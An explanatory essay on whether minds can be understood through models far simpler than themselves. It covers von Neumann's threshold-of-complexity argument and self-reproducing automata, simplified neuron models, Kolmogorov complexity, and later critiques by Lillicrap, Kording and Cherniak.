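# Can a mind be understood through models far simpler than itself? The threshold-of-complexity argument and its critics

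## What it means to understand a mind through a simpler model

Scientists who study minds mostly work with stand-ins such as equations, computer programs and small artificial networks. Nearly all of these are reduced models, deliberately made much simpler than the system they represent. Researchers disagree about how far simplification can go. According to the threshold-of-complexity argument, which goes back to a lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann, the behaviour worth explaining appears only above a certain level of complexity, so a model below that level won't show it. Defenders of simple models answer that every science advances by leaving things out, and that the study of minds is no exception.

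Building a fuller model runs into a difficulty known as Bonini's paradox. As a doctoral student at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, Charles Bonini wrote a computer simulation of a hypothetical firm that made decisions such as how much to produce and what prices to charge. The program quickly simulated many years of decisions, and Bonini could vary the firm's decision rules and its surroundings. But he could not explain the results. The model was so complex, he wrote in 1963, that "we cannot pinpoint the explicit causal mechanism" in it. Starbuck, a fellow student who had tried to simulate a firm and given up, tells the story in *Why I Stopped Trying to Understand the Real World* (2004). He argues more generally that as a model grows more realistic, it becomes just as hard to understand as the process it represents. Recording the program's steps does not help much, since the record is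 so long that reading it becomes a research problem in itself.

Part of the difficulty comes from the limits of the person using the model. *Modeling complexity*, a study of how systems biologists build their models, argues that people can hold only a limited number of interactions in working memory at once, and that diagrams and computers extend that limit but don't remove it, because a person still has to draw the inference.

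The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener had addressed the same problem in 1945, in a paper that Shalizi, in *Opening a Closed Box*, counts among the first self-conscious accounts of how and why scientists use models. Its best-known line is a joke: "The best material model of a cat is another, or preferably the same, cat." A perfect model of a cat would be as hard to explain as the cat itself. As Podnieks (2018) recounts in *Philosophy of Modeling*, Rosenblueth and Wiener held that nobody can grasp any substantial part of the universe without abstraction, which they defined as replacing that part with "a model of similar but simpler structure". They thought that partial models, though imperfect, were the best a finite mind could have.

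*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a paper on artificial models of human cognition, calls this the Wiener paradox and pairs it with a remark by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. If a model of thought has no restrictions, any computer program with the right outputs will do, but a modeller who imposes every possible restriction ends up reproducing a whole human being. Useful models fall between these extremes, and the hard part is choosing the level of detail.

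Modellers usually assume that a phenomenon has what Edmonds, in *The inevitable “layering” of models to extend the reach of our understanding*, calls a "sweet spot", where a model is just simple enough to work with and still good enough to be informative. Edmonds doubts that every phenomenon has one. If a phenomenon has none, any model of it that a person can fully understand is inadequate. The two camps dispute whether this is true of minds.

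### Fewer parts, simpler parts, fewer variables

A model can simplify a mind in several ways, and an objection to one does not necessarily apply to the others. An imaginary patch of brain might have 10,000 neurons (nerve cells), each receiving signals from 1,000 others.

A scaled-down model has the same kind of parts as the original, but fewer of them. A modeller might build a network of only 100 neurons, each as detailed as in the full-sized version. Such a network is like a small wooden car in a wind tunnel, which has the real car's shape but not its material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* uses the car as an example and notes that no scale model is faithful in every respect. Similarly, no cell in a network of 100 can receive signals from 1,000 others, so the modeller must either give each cell less input or make each input stronger to compensate. Both changes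 alter the signals a cell receives.

A simplified-part model keeps all 10,000 neurons and the wiring between them, but replaces each neuron with something cruder.

A coarse-grained model describes a patch of neurons by a few summary variables, such as their average firing rate, without representing each neuron.

The threshold-of-complexity argument applies most directly to scaled-down models, because they have fewer parts than the original. A simplified-part model has as many parts as the original, so if it fails, the cause is what the modeller removed from each part rather than the model's size.

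### Two simplified nerve cells

A real neuron has a voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons raise or lower it, and when it rises far enough, the cell produces a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels on to other cells. Anyone modeling a neuron has to decide how much of this the model needs.

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts left almost all of a neuron's biological detail out of their model. Their unit either fires or doesn't, and it fires when enough of its inputs are active at once. A unit with two inputs computes the logical "and" if it needs both to be active, and "or" if it needs only one. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), they argued that because real neurons also fire in an all-or-none way, propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") can describe the activity of a net of them, with some additions for nets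 that contain loops. They also showed the converse, that for any logical expression that meets certain conditions, there is a net that behaves as the expression describes. A less famous result in the paper, that many rival assumptions about the physiology are equivalent, matters more here. For every net built on one assumption, there is a net built on the rival assumption that gives the same results. This was early support for the idea that some biological detail makes no difference to what a network can compute, though it leaves open whether the equivalent net is the same size or works at the same speed.

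The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron keeps a little more. Teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh arrive at it by starting from the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a detailed account of how a spike arises, and asking which details a modeller can throw away. What remains is a voltage V that obeys one equation:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

V_rest is the cell's voltage when it receives no input, I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's electrical resistance, and the time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage responds. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls V back towards V_rest, and the second is the input, which pushes V away from it. Notes from the Gershman Lab compare the membrane to a simple, leaky electrical circuit that current charges and a spike discharges. The equation doesn't include the spike itself, so the modeller adds a rule by hand. When V reaches a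 threshold, the model records a spike, returns V to a reset value, and waits a few milliseconds before starting again.

Some numbers make this concrete. Let the cell rest at −70 millivolts, with a threshold at −50, a reset to −70, a resistance of 100 megaohms and a time constant of 20 milliseconds, which is the typical figure in the course notes *Leaky Integrate-and-Fire Model Neuron*. Switch on a steady current of 0.3 nanoamps. Then R·I is 30 millivolts, and the solution of the equation is

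V(t) = −70 + 30 × (1 − e^(−t/20))

with t in milliseconds. Left alone, the voltage would level off at −40. It gets to the threshold of −50 when it has climbed 20 of those 30 millivolts, that is, when e^(−t/20) = 1/3, which gives t = 20 × ln 3, or about 22 milliseconds. Add a pause of 4 milliseconds after each spike, the value in a handout from NYU, and the cell fires every 26 milliseconds, about 38 times a second. Double the current and the climb takes only 8 milliseconds, so the rate rises to about 83. Halve the original current and the voltage levels off at −55, below the threshold, and the cell never fires at all.

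So one line of mathematics and a firing rule give a cell that does not fire when input is weak and fires faster as strong input grows. This model is called a point neuron because it has no spatial shape, only a single voltage and the rule. A real neuron has long branches, and the position of an input on them may matter. Neuromatch notes in its teaching material on computational neuroscience that the model adds up its inputs linearly across space and time, and that its voltage changes much more slowly near the threshold than a real neuron's does. Because the spike comes from a rule, the model also cannot explain how a real cell makes one.

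### Replacing many cells with one number

*Coarse-Grained Neural Network Model of the Basal Ganglia* takes simplification further, modeling a group of structures deep in the brain that help an animal learn from reward. Earlier models represented each structure with a large collection of biologically plausible neurons. The new one keeps the connections between structures but describes a whole group of cells by a single equation for its average activity over time. This coarse-grained model still reproduces typical human results on several learning tasks, including one in which the rewarded choice changes partway through. Its builders say they gave up flexibility for a model whose signals a reader can follow.

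An average hides differences among the things it averages. A mean rate of 20 spikes a second fits a group in which every cell fires 20 times a second, or one in which half the cells fire 40 times and the rest stay silent. If the next structure receives input only from the silent half, it gets no spikes from the group, even though the mean is still 20. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) describes a trade-off in which grouping neurons into populations loses the local circuits, while concentrating on the local circuits makes it impossible to see the state of the whole brain.

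### Artificial neural networks

Artificial neural networks are distant relatives of the McCulloch–Pitts unit. *Cutting Through the Confusion and Hype* (2024) describes them as layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called a weight, or parameter. The weight sets how strongly one unit's output affects the next. A typical unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed, simple function. In training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how wrong its answers are and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. A network with several layers between input and output is a deep network. A recurrent neural network also carries a state forward from one moment to the next, so its response can depend on what came earlier.

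Researchers use such networks as reduced models of brains, but a large trained network is also a complex system that needs explaining. It is unusually convenient to study because anyone who has the network can read every weight exactly, though knowing the weights is not enough to know what they do. *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* contrasts deep networks with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods, whose assumptions can be stated very briefly: people tend to move away when their own group is clearly in the minority. Schelling chose that rule himself, whereas the designers of a deep network write only the training procedure. The rules inside the network come out of training and involve too many parameters for anyone to summarise easily, so Bonini's problem arises here too.

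### A large system can have a short theory

The complexity of a system differs from the complexity of a theory about it. A system's complexity depends on the number of its parts and how they interact, while a theory's complexity depends on how much one has to write down, and then follow, to account for some behaviour of the system.

A container of gas holds an immense number of colliding molecules, yet the simple equation PV = RT, where R is the gas constant, relates its pressure, volume and temperature. *Models in biology* (Gunawardena, 2014) gives an example from living tissue. In an embryo, the blocks of tissue along the back form one after another, about every two hours in the mouse. The biologist Julian Lewis modelled the timing with little more than a gene whose protein, after a delay, switches the gene off. In the model, if the protein's half-life were just ten minutes longer, the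 rhythm would die out after three or four beats. Experimenters then bred mice with a longer-lived version of the protein, and the embryos formed three or four distinct blocks before the pattern became disorganised. The model omits much of what happens in real tissue, including signals between cells and a lot of random variation, and cells taken out of the tissue have irregular rhythms. Gunawardena finds the success "distinctly spooky", because nobody has shown how such simple behaviour arises from the molecular detail.

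We therefore can't infer from the number of neurons how long a theory of the mind must be, but these examples don't prove that a short one exists either. It is far from obvious that neurons are interchangeable in producing thought, as gas molecules are in producing pressure. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) is mostly sympathetic to simple models, but accepts that perhaps no simple model can predict something as complex as object recognition well. *Lost in translation*, which discusses clinical neurology, says more bluntly that a system is complex if it requires a complex model to describe it, and that researchers should get used to this. That is fair, but to establish that a complex model is required, someone still has to show that shorter descriptions fail, and for which behaviour.

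### What "understanding" may demand

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky proposed in 1965, as Podnieks reports, that one thing is a model of another to the extent that an observer can use it to answer questions that interest them. On this view, whether a model is good enough depends on the questions. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) sorts scientific problems into "what", "how" and "why" problems, and points out that a model can suit one kind and not another. People make at least four different demands of a model of a mind.

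The most modest demand on a model is to predict what a person or an animal will do next from what it has encountered so far. A harder demand is to predict the effect of an intervention, such as a drug, an injury or a changed connection. A model that meets the first demand can fail this one, because it may rely on a regularity that holds only while nobody interferes. The mouse experiment was a test of this harder kind. A third demand is to explain why the behaviour occurs, by identifying the features responsible for it and showing how they produce it. The last is to be able to build the system being modelled. Gunawardena mentions a model of how a cell keeps its internal compartments distinct, and thinks the most compelling test would be to assemble such compartments in a test tube from a minimal set of proteins.

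People can build, control or predict a system without being able to explain it. Bonini built a working simulation of a firm and could change it however he liked, but he still could not say why it behaved as it did. Engineers who train large neural networks are in much the same position. *Lost in translation* argues that if an opaque model best predicts how a patient will respond to treatment, it is worth following in the clinic even if nobody can put its workings into words. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, by contrast, explains very clearly why a cell ignores weak input, but no one could build a cell from it.

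People on the two sides of the dispute over reduced models often have different items on this list in mind. Someone who says that a small model cannot capture a mind may be talking about building, and mean that the model will never do what a mind does. A psychologist who forecasts people's choices from a handful of variables, and calls that understanding, is talking about prediction, so the two have not yet contradicted each other.

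They may also disagree about whether a person has to be able to follow the explanation. *What is Interpretability?* maintains that an explanation made worse by extra complexity can still be an explanation. Starbuck argues that if the purpose of a theory is to enhance human understanding, theorists have to respect the limits of human cognition. On this view, an account of the mind that no human can follow fails to serve its purpose, however accurate it is.

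## Von Neumann's argument from a threshold of complexity

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann compared the computers of his day with the human nervous system and asked what kind of theory could cover both. The text is a lecture he gave to psychologists and biologists at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena on 20 September 1948. He used "automaton" to mean any system that runs through its operations by itself, whether an engineer built it or it grew.

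The largest computers of the time had about 20,000 switching elements, while the central nervous system has, by the estimate von Neumann used, around 10 billion neurons. Nobody had any experience with systems that complex. Von Neumann left the inner workings of a single neuron to the physiologists and studied what large numbers of neurons could do together, treating each one as a "black box" that gives a fixed response to a fixed stimulus. His argument about the limits of simple models therefore started from a simplified model of the neuron. To keep the discussion simple, he left out two facts he knew, that a real neuron is only roughly an on-off device and that the body also signals through chemicals in the blood.

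### What a network can do

The boxes came from McCulloch and Pitts. As von Neumann stated their theorem, if a behavior can be described completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words, some finite network of these boxes can produce it. He thought this refuted the common claim that certain functions of the nervous system are beyond any mechanism, because describing such a function exactly shows that a network can perform it.

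He gave an example in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which the logician Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death. Some people had called human behaviour non-quantitative, apparently assuming that a quantitative mechanism has to rank its inputs from strongest to weakest and can never prefer them in a circle. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann (1966) answered with three neurons. Input a excites the first neuron and inhibits the second, input b excites the second and inhibits the third, and input c excites the third and inhibits the first. When two inputs are stimulated together, a overrides b, b overrides c, and c overrides a.

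Von Neumann told the Illinois audience that the theorem does not prove that nature uses such circuits, or that the features of a real neuron missing from the model are inessential. Warren McCulloch himself, who was at the Pasadena lecture, said that the theory doesn't explain how a brain carries out a particular operation; a scientist needs the wiring diagram for that.

The anatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó objected more pointedly that he could remember what von Neumann had said and the McCulloch–Pitts automaton could not. Von Neumann replied that one can build a memory out of switching units, but that this is inefficient and nature probably doesn't do it. His Illinois figures show how inefficient it is. The ENIAC, an early computer that stored numbers in its switching elements, had about 20,000 vacuum tubes and held only 20 decimal numbers. Von Neumann cited estimates of human memory of around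 10^16 binary digits, a million times the number of neurons. A network of idealised neurons could therefore reproduce remembering perfectly without storing memories the way brains do.

### When a thing is its own simplest description

The theorem is useful only to someone who can supply the description. Von Neumann used the recognition of triangles to show how an attempt to describe something might fail. A figure with three straight sides is easy to define, but people also recognise triangles with curved or unfinished sides, and triangles that are only a patch of shading. Each addition lengthens the description, and the boundary of what counts as a triangle stays vague. Triangles are also a tiny fraction of the likenesses that people can see, which he called "visual analogy". He thought nobody would try to define visual analogy in general within any practical amount of space. The simplest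 way to define it may be to list the connections of the visual part of the brain, which he estimated in his Illinois lectures at roughly 2 billion neurons.

A description of what a simple machine does is normally shorter than its circuit diagram. Von Neumann suspected that for very complicated machines the description is longer than the diagram. If so, the theorem is still true but no longer helps, because using it requires writing out the description first.

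The physiologist Ralph Gerard asked whether there was a catch in having to put the behaviour into words. Von Neumann thought that in ten or twenty years somebody might write down everything the nervous system visibly does, and the theorem would then yield a network that does all of it. But he suspected that this network would be much larger than a brain, and possibly too large to fit into the physical universe. "Haven't we lost the true problem in the process?" he asked. The problem worth solving was to find a network that fits inside a skull, runs on the body's energy supply and can grow under the control of genes.

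His answer raises problems for both sides of the dispute over reduced models. The imagined network reproduces every behaviour but explains nothing, so matching behaviour is not enough for understanding. Yet the network fails because it is too big. If a brain does the same work with far fewer parts, it must organise them efficiently, in a way that a theory could describe. Von Neumann still thought that understanding the nervous system required a new, essentially logical theory, though he expected logic to move towards neurology much more than the reverse.

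Von Neumann also claimed mathematical support for the idea that complicated things are simpler than their descriptions, but the support is weak. In Illinois he cited a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, admitting that he was twisting it a little. Burks could not work out which theorem he meant, so he wrote to Gödel, whose reply he printed in his edition of von Neumann's lectures. Gödel had never discussed the matter with von Neumann, but guessed that he meant the proof that truth for the sentences of a language cannot be defined within that language. It follows from this proof that describing what a mechanism does may require more abstract terms than describing the mechanism itself, but not that it requires more symbols. Gödel agreed with Burks that the description of what the mechanism does might well be the shorter one.

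Gödel saw a better example in Turing's universal machine, a single computing machine that can imitate any other. The machine itself has a short description, but no procedure can predict its behaviour in all cases, so a complete account of that behaviour would have to list infinitely many instances. This holds only if a complete account must let us work out every answer mechanically, which is a demanding standard.

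### The letter to Wiener

Von Neumann had been unhappy with research on the brain for some time. Istrail and Marcus, in *Turing and von Neumann's Brains and their Computers*, quote a 1946 letter in which he told Norbert Wiener that the work of Turing, Pitts and McCulloch had left the situation "rather worse than before". He reasoned that if a suitable network can do anything, watching what an organism does gives no clue to which network it contains. Only microscopic study of the cells could.

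The instruments for such a study did not exist. Lamm, in *Theoreticians as Professional Outsiders*, dates the letter to 29 November and quotes from it. Von Neumann wrote that studying the brain with the methods of neurology was like trying to understand the ENIAC with no instrument smaller than about two feet across and no way of intervening more delicate than a fire hose. He remarked, in a passage that Istrail and Marcus also quote, that he and his colleagues had begun with "the most complicated object under the sun".

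He proposed studying viruses instead, including bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), because a complete understanding of them seemed possible. He was changing the question, not treating a virus as a simplified model of a brain. The fundamental property of viruses is that they reproduce, and Lamm recounts that von Neumann worked extensively on a formal analysis of how anything can reproduce.

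### A machine that builds its own copy

Experience with machinery suggests that a maker has to be more complicated than what it makes. A machine tool must somehow contain a full plan of its product and the means to carry it out. Von Neumann called this tendency degenerative, since each generation would be simpler than the last. But living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and their descendants have become more complicated through evolution.

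Turing's universal machine suggested a solution. It can imitate machines larger than itself because the extra complexity is in the instructions it receives. Von Neumann wanted a machine that could build other machines from instructions, much as Turing's imitates them. He imagined it floating in a reservoir among an unlimited supply of loose parts. About a dozen types of part would be enough, and in Illinois he named some of them: neurons, a "muscle", parts that make and cut connections, and parts that supply energy. He admitted that only common sense can guide the choice of parts, since the problem becomes trivial if each part is as capable as a whole organism and gets lost in chemical detail if the parts are single atoms.

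The construction in the Hixon lecture has four steps.

1. Automaton A is a general constructor. It receives an instruction I, which is a chain of parts that encodes the plan of some automaton, and it assembles that automaton from the reservoir.
2. Automaton B is a copier. It duplicates any instruction without carrying it out.
3. A controller, C, makes A build the automaton that I describes, then makes B copy I. It inserts the copy into the new automaton and sets it loose.
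4. Call A, B and C together D. Write an instruction I_D that describes D, and insert it into D. The result, E, builds another E.

A plan of the whole machine would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on forever. Von Neumann avoids this regress by letting I_D describe only D, the machine without its instruction. A follows I_D to build a new D, and B copies I_D for the new D to carry.

He compared the instruction to a gene and the copying to the duplication of genetic material, five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA. If the instruction describes D together with some further device F, the machine makes an F as well as a copy of itself. A random change in the description of D will usually be lethal, but a change in the description of F does no such harm and is passed on to the offspring. Von Neumann concluded that complication is degenerative below a certain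 minimum level, and that above it automata can reproduce themselves or even build more complicated ones.

A model below this level would mislead. Without the copier B, for example, the machine can still build a body from its instruction, but the offspring has no instruction and so builds nothing. Someone who studied only this smaller machine would conclude that every line of automata dies out after one generation, which is true of the smaller machine but false of the full one.

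However, von Neumann proved less than his conclusion suggests. His construction shows that a machine of finite complexity can reproduce itself, but it does not rule out self-reproduction by something simpler or establish where the minimum lies. He wrote only that complication at the lower levels is "probably" degenerative. He also conceded that "complication" was a vague idea, by which he meant how involved an object's operations are rather than how involved the object is. He said in Illinois that by taking the parts for granted he had thrown out half of the problem, perhaps the more important half. He did not try to explain how real molecules come to form such parts.

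### What the biologists objected to

The biologist Paul Weiss doubted that any such machine could resemble a nervous system. Experimenters cut and rearrange nerves in many ways, and the animal often copes. An engineer can build in safeguards against expected errors, but in Weiss's view no one could have expected all of these.

Von Neumann answered that a designer needs to foresee errors only by type. If a circuit works as long as no resistor drifts more than 10 per cent from its proper value, it will survive any disturbance that stays within that limit, whatever the cause. He also gave the example of a machine that makes one mistake in 10^10 operations. On a problem that needs 10^12 operations, it will make about 100 mistakes, which makes it useless. If three such machines run side by side, with their results compared after every operation and any two that agree overruling the third, the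 calculation fails only if two machines err at the same step. The chance of that is 3 × 10^−20 for each operation, and about one in 33 million for the whole problem. This estimate assumes that the machines err independently, which injured nerves may not do, but it shows that reliability can depend more on how the parts are organised than on how good each part is.

The neurophysiologist John Eccles was harsher. In a review of the symposium, quoted by Lamm, he called the self-reproducing automaton a caricature of reproduction because it assumes a "supervising genius" who designs the machine and puts the first instructions into it. The automaton does need such a designer, so it cannot explain how life began. But von Neumann was asking whether a machine can reproduce without any loss of complexity, and one example on paper is enough to answer that. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote to von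 Neumann in 1955 to ask what his work implied about the minimal information needed for self-reproduction. Lederberg was looking for the least biological structure that could reproduce itself, and, as Lamm explains, the model could not identify it.

### How the definition moves the threshold

Nobody could simply state the minimum, partly because it depends on what counts as self-reproduction. The geneticist Lionel Penrose made wooden tiles that can hook together in either of two ways. When a row of loose tiles is shaken, nothing happens, but if one hooked pair is added as a "seed", the others hook together in the same way as the seed. Lamm wonders whether this counts as reproduction.

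Von Neumann later moved his automaton onto a grid of cells, each of which can be in any of 29 states and changes according to the states of its neighbours. McMullin, in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, follows the efforts of later researchers to say what was special about it. In 1970 Burks pointed out that cells with only two states are enough for a trivial kind of reproduction. If a cell switches to state one whenever a neighbour is in state one, a single cell in state one "reproduces" itself in every direction. Burks concluded that a self-reproducing automaton must have some minimal complexity for the result to mean anything, and he required that it also be a Turing machine, that is, a computer.

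Three years later Gabor Herman met the requirement with cells that spread like a crystal and also carry the working part of a universal computer, yet are simpler than von Neumann's. Herman concluded that computing power is beside the point. In 1984 Christopher Langton proposed instead that a machine reproduces in the full sense if it uses its description twice, once to copy it and once to decode it. Von Neumann's automaton does this, but so does a small looping pattern that Langton designed, which McMullin considers trivial. Von Neumann had himself worried about counting trivial cases as reproduction. He told the Illinois audience that crystals reproduce on any naive definition, and that one way to exclude them is to require that the thing can also pass on mutations.

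The threshold for self-reproduction can therefore be a single cell or an elaborate machine, depending on the definition. Burks's repair also shows that once a definition includes a minimum of complexity, it is no discovery that simple systems fall short of it. McMullin thinks von Neumann's real problem was how machines can go on producing more complex machines without limit, and most of the trivial examples have no bearing on that.

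In minds too, telling triangles from squares, seeing likenesses in general and holding a conversation may each have a different threshold of complexity, or none. Anyone who claims that a small model must lack "intelligence" has to say which behaviour they mean before a small model turns out to have it.

### Turing, Lucas and Anderson

Turing also described a threshold in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), while answering an objection that goes back to Ada Lovelace, that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. He compared a mind to an atomic pile. In a pile below the critical size, a neutron from outside sets off a disturbance that dies away, while in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. Turing suggested that most human minds are "sub-critical", since an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are "super-critical" and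 may turn one idea into a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him very definitely sub-critical, and he asked whether a machine could be made super-critical. He did not claim that the argument was convincing.

It does make a good example of a threshold that a tiny model can capture. Suppose that each idea leads on average to r further ideas. If r is below 1, one idea produces on average 1/(1 − r) ideas in all, counting itself. The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If r is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. The formula shows where the threshold is and why it is there, whereas observing a sub-critical mind from outside would reveal little about what happens beyond it.

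The philosopher John Lucas discussed the passage in his paper *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), which uses Gödel's theorem to argue that no machine can be an adequate model of a mind. Lucas granted that a machine above a certain level of complexity might become unpredictable even in principle and start to have a mind of its own. But he argued that it would then no longer be a machine in the relevant sense, because people who explain minds mechanically claim to understand the whole through the operation of its parts. The weak step in this argument is from unpredictable to unmechanical. Von Neumann had told his Illinois audience about Turing's proof that no automaton can predict the behaviour of every other automaton, and the automata in that proof are entirely mechanical, with fully known rules.

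The title of physicist Philip Anderson's paper *More Is Different* (1972) gave the general idea its slogan. Anderson argued that even if everything obeys a few simple laws, it does not follow that anyone could reconstruct the world from them. His examples include a series of molecules. Ammonia is a small pyramid of four atoms that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second, so over time it favours neither orientation. A similar molecule about twice as heavy does this at a tenth of the rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms does not invert and keeps its left- or right-handed shape. The same laws govern all three, but someone who used ammonia as a scaled-down model of sugar would miss handedness.

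Anderson thought that each new level of complexity needs its own concepts, but he did not conclude that large systems are beyond understanding. He used one such concept, broken symmetry, to explain molecules, crystals and superconductors. His paper supports the claim that new behaviour can appear as a system grows, and it also shows that the explanation may be short.

### The argument in numbered steps

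Von Neumann never wrote the case against simple models out as a formal argument. Put together from these sources, it would go like this:

1. The behaviour of interest occurs only in systems whose complexity is at least C.
2. Any model that a person can grasp has a complexity below C.
3. So no model that a person can grasp shows the behaviour.
4. A model that does not show the behaviour cannot explain it.
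5. So no model that a person can grasp explains the behaviour.

Step 3 follows from the first two only if "complexity" means the same thing in both, and it doesn't. Premise 1 refers to the complexity of a system, but a person in premise 2 is limited by the complexity of a theory. The clearest counterexample is E, the idealised automaton von Neumann used to argue for the threshold. E would take a great many parts to build and is above the threshold by design. But its description uses about a dozen types of part and four steps, and an attentive reader can follow it in a few minutes.

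A defender can repair premise 2 by claiming that every adequate description of a mind is too long for anyone to follow. That may be true, and von Neumann's remarks on visual analogy suggest it. But this is a separate claim that minds are incompressible, and the existence of a threshold does not support it.

The argument still holds against scaled-down models. If a behaviour needs 10,000 neurons, a network of 100 won't show it, just as the machine without a copier can't build machines that reproduce. But Premise 1 has to be established for each behaviour, by measurement where possible.

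Premise 4 is also doubtful. A written proof that machines can reproduce explains how they could, even though the proof itself does not reproduce. Even a model that gets the behaviour wrong may be worth having. McCulloch told the meeting in Pasadena that a psychiatrist is like someone who has to deal with an enemy's machine without a blueprint. He said his field first needed "not a correct theory, but some theory to start from", so that researchers could ask a question that had an answer, if only to learn that they had been entirely mistaken. *Introduction to Volume I*, which opens McCulloch's collected works, similarly says that his own theory of the brain is certainly wrong, but wrong in the way that Bohr's picture of the atom was, and that it contains the seeds of a new theory.

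## The argument that minds have no short description

The threshold argument has trouble with machines that are large but easy to describe. A second argument against reduced models avoids this problem because it is about how long a description of a mind must be. A person knows a great many things, mostly separate facts about a complicated world, and no short description can contain them all. Von Neumann came close to this argument when he suggested that the simplest description of visual recognition might be the visual part of the brain. If the argument is correct, a compact model of a mind fails whether or not there is a complexity threshold.

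### Measuring the length of a description

The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string of symbols and then stops. A string of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 has a very short program, which prints "01" 500,000 times. A record of a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no short program. It is incompressible, meaning that the best available program is "print" followed by the whole record.

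Most strings, like the coin record, have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits (bits), but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs with fewer than n − 10 bits. So fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld note in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that no procedure can compute the length of the shortest program for every string. Finding a program that works only puts an upper limit on that length. The digits of π look random, yet a short program can print as many of them as anyone wants. Failing to find a short description of a mind is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

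### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, use compression to ask what anyone can understand about a trained network or a brain. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it distinguishes a cat from a dog.

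Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording roughly estimate that Go has 10^1600 reasonably likely games (800 moves with 100 options each), so advice that eliminates half of them still leaves 5 × 10^1599. The rules of good play have a heavy tail, meaning that a student who has learned any small number of them would still play considerably better after learning the rest. Writers have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, largely without success.

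People can do much more than play Go. Lillicrap and Kording cite estimates that a person knows roughly 30,000 categories of object and stores more than a megabyte of information about their own language. The language figure comes from a study by Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi, who estimated about 1.5 megabytes, or 12 million bits. Much of what people know is like their knowledge of balloons, in that some facts cannot be worked out from the others. Balloons are rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones.

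Lillicrap and Kording conclude from this that a compact model can't do what people do. A model that matched human performance would have to contain the knowledge behind it, and most of that knowledge comes from a world that can't be compressed into a short description. They make an exception for domains where the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps the eyes steady while the head turns.

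Lillicrap and Kording also point to attempts to shrink networks by training a small network to imitate a large one. They report that, for a standard test of image recognition, engineers could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people can't understand the small networks either. These results don't support the idea that a theory of the network could fit on a page, but they do show that much of the large network was unnecessary.

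Go is an awkward example for the argument. A Go program can learn by playing against itself, so its weights depend only on the rules of the game, a few screens of training code and some random numbers that a short program can supply. Anyone who reruns the training exactly gets the same weights, so by Kolmogorov's measure the weights have a short description. That description doesn't help a player who wants to know why a move is good, and nobody has a short description of Go that a person can use. The balloon example supports the argument better, because facts about clowns can't be computed from a learning rule.

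### Studying how the brain learns

Lillicrap and Kording propose studying what sets the brain up instead of what it ends up containing. Human DNA carries at most 6·10^9 bits. Much of it is redundant, most of it does not code for proteins, and only some of the 20,000 or so genes are involved in the brain. They suggest describing a brain as engineers describe a neural network, by giving its architecture, learning rule and objective, and then pointing to the data. Researchers who map brain connections would look for large-scale anatomy and recurring circuits, which are probably genetic, and focus less on the exact connections between individual neurons, which are probably learned.

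The DNA figure of 750 megabytes is 500 times the estimate for language. It therefore supports the claim that the inherited part of a mind is the simple part only if much of the DNA is redundant, and Lillicrap and Kording admit that nobody knows how much information the non-coding parts carry.

They also allow that somebody may yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, and that real brains, if they divide neatly into modules, for example, may be easier to understand than artificial networks. They suggest looking for a proof that understanding a trained network is impossible, but don't offer one.

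### Why a brain is not like a gas

Many neuroscientists hope for a description at a level between single cells and behaviour, and they often appeal to the short law that relates the pressure and temperature of a gas.

Lillicrap and Kording think comparing a brain to a gas is misleading. The atoms of a gas are identical and interchangeable, and they have short memories, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique, with a memory that effectively goes back to the animal's birth. Swapping two neurons, unlike swapping two atoms, may make the animal lose something it had learned, because each neuron has connections that took years to form. Averaging over neurons discards these differences.

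That is a good reason to doubt that a few averages could recognise balloons, but not to doubt every summary. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a lossy model of how the brain computes eye movements might predict those movements well enough for some practical purpose.

### A program too big to check

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak had made a related argument in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988). He supposed that the mind is a kind of program and asked how long that program would be.

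He allows 100,000 entries for words and concepts, 100,000 for general facts and 100,000 for goals. For memories of events, he supposes that a person learns something new every minute of a 70-year life, except for the third spent in dreamless sleep, and forgets nine-tenths of it, which leaves more than two million. Another 600,000 items cover perception and movement. The total is about three million, and he treats anything up to ten million as plausible. As a check, he calculates that if the human cortex held ten million items, each could use a million synapses (connections between neurons), enough to store about 60 typed pages.

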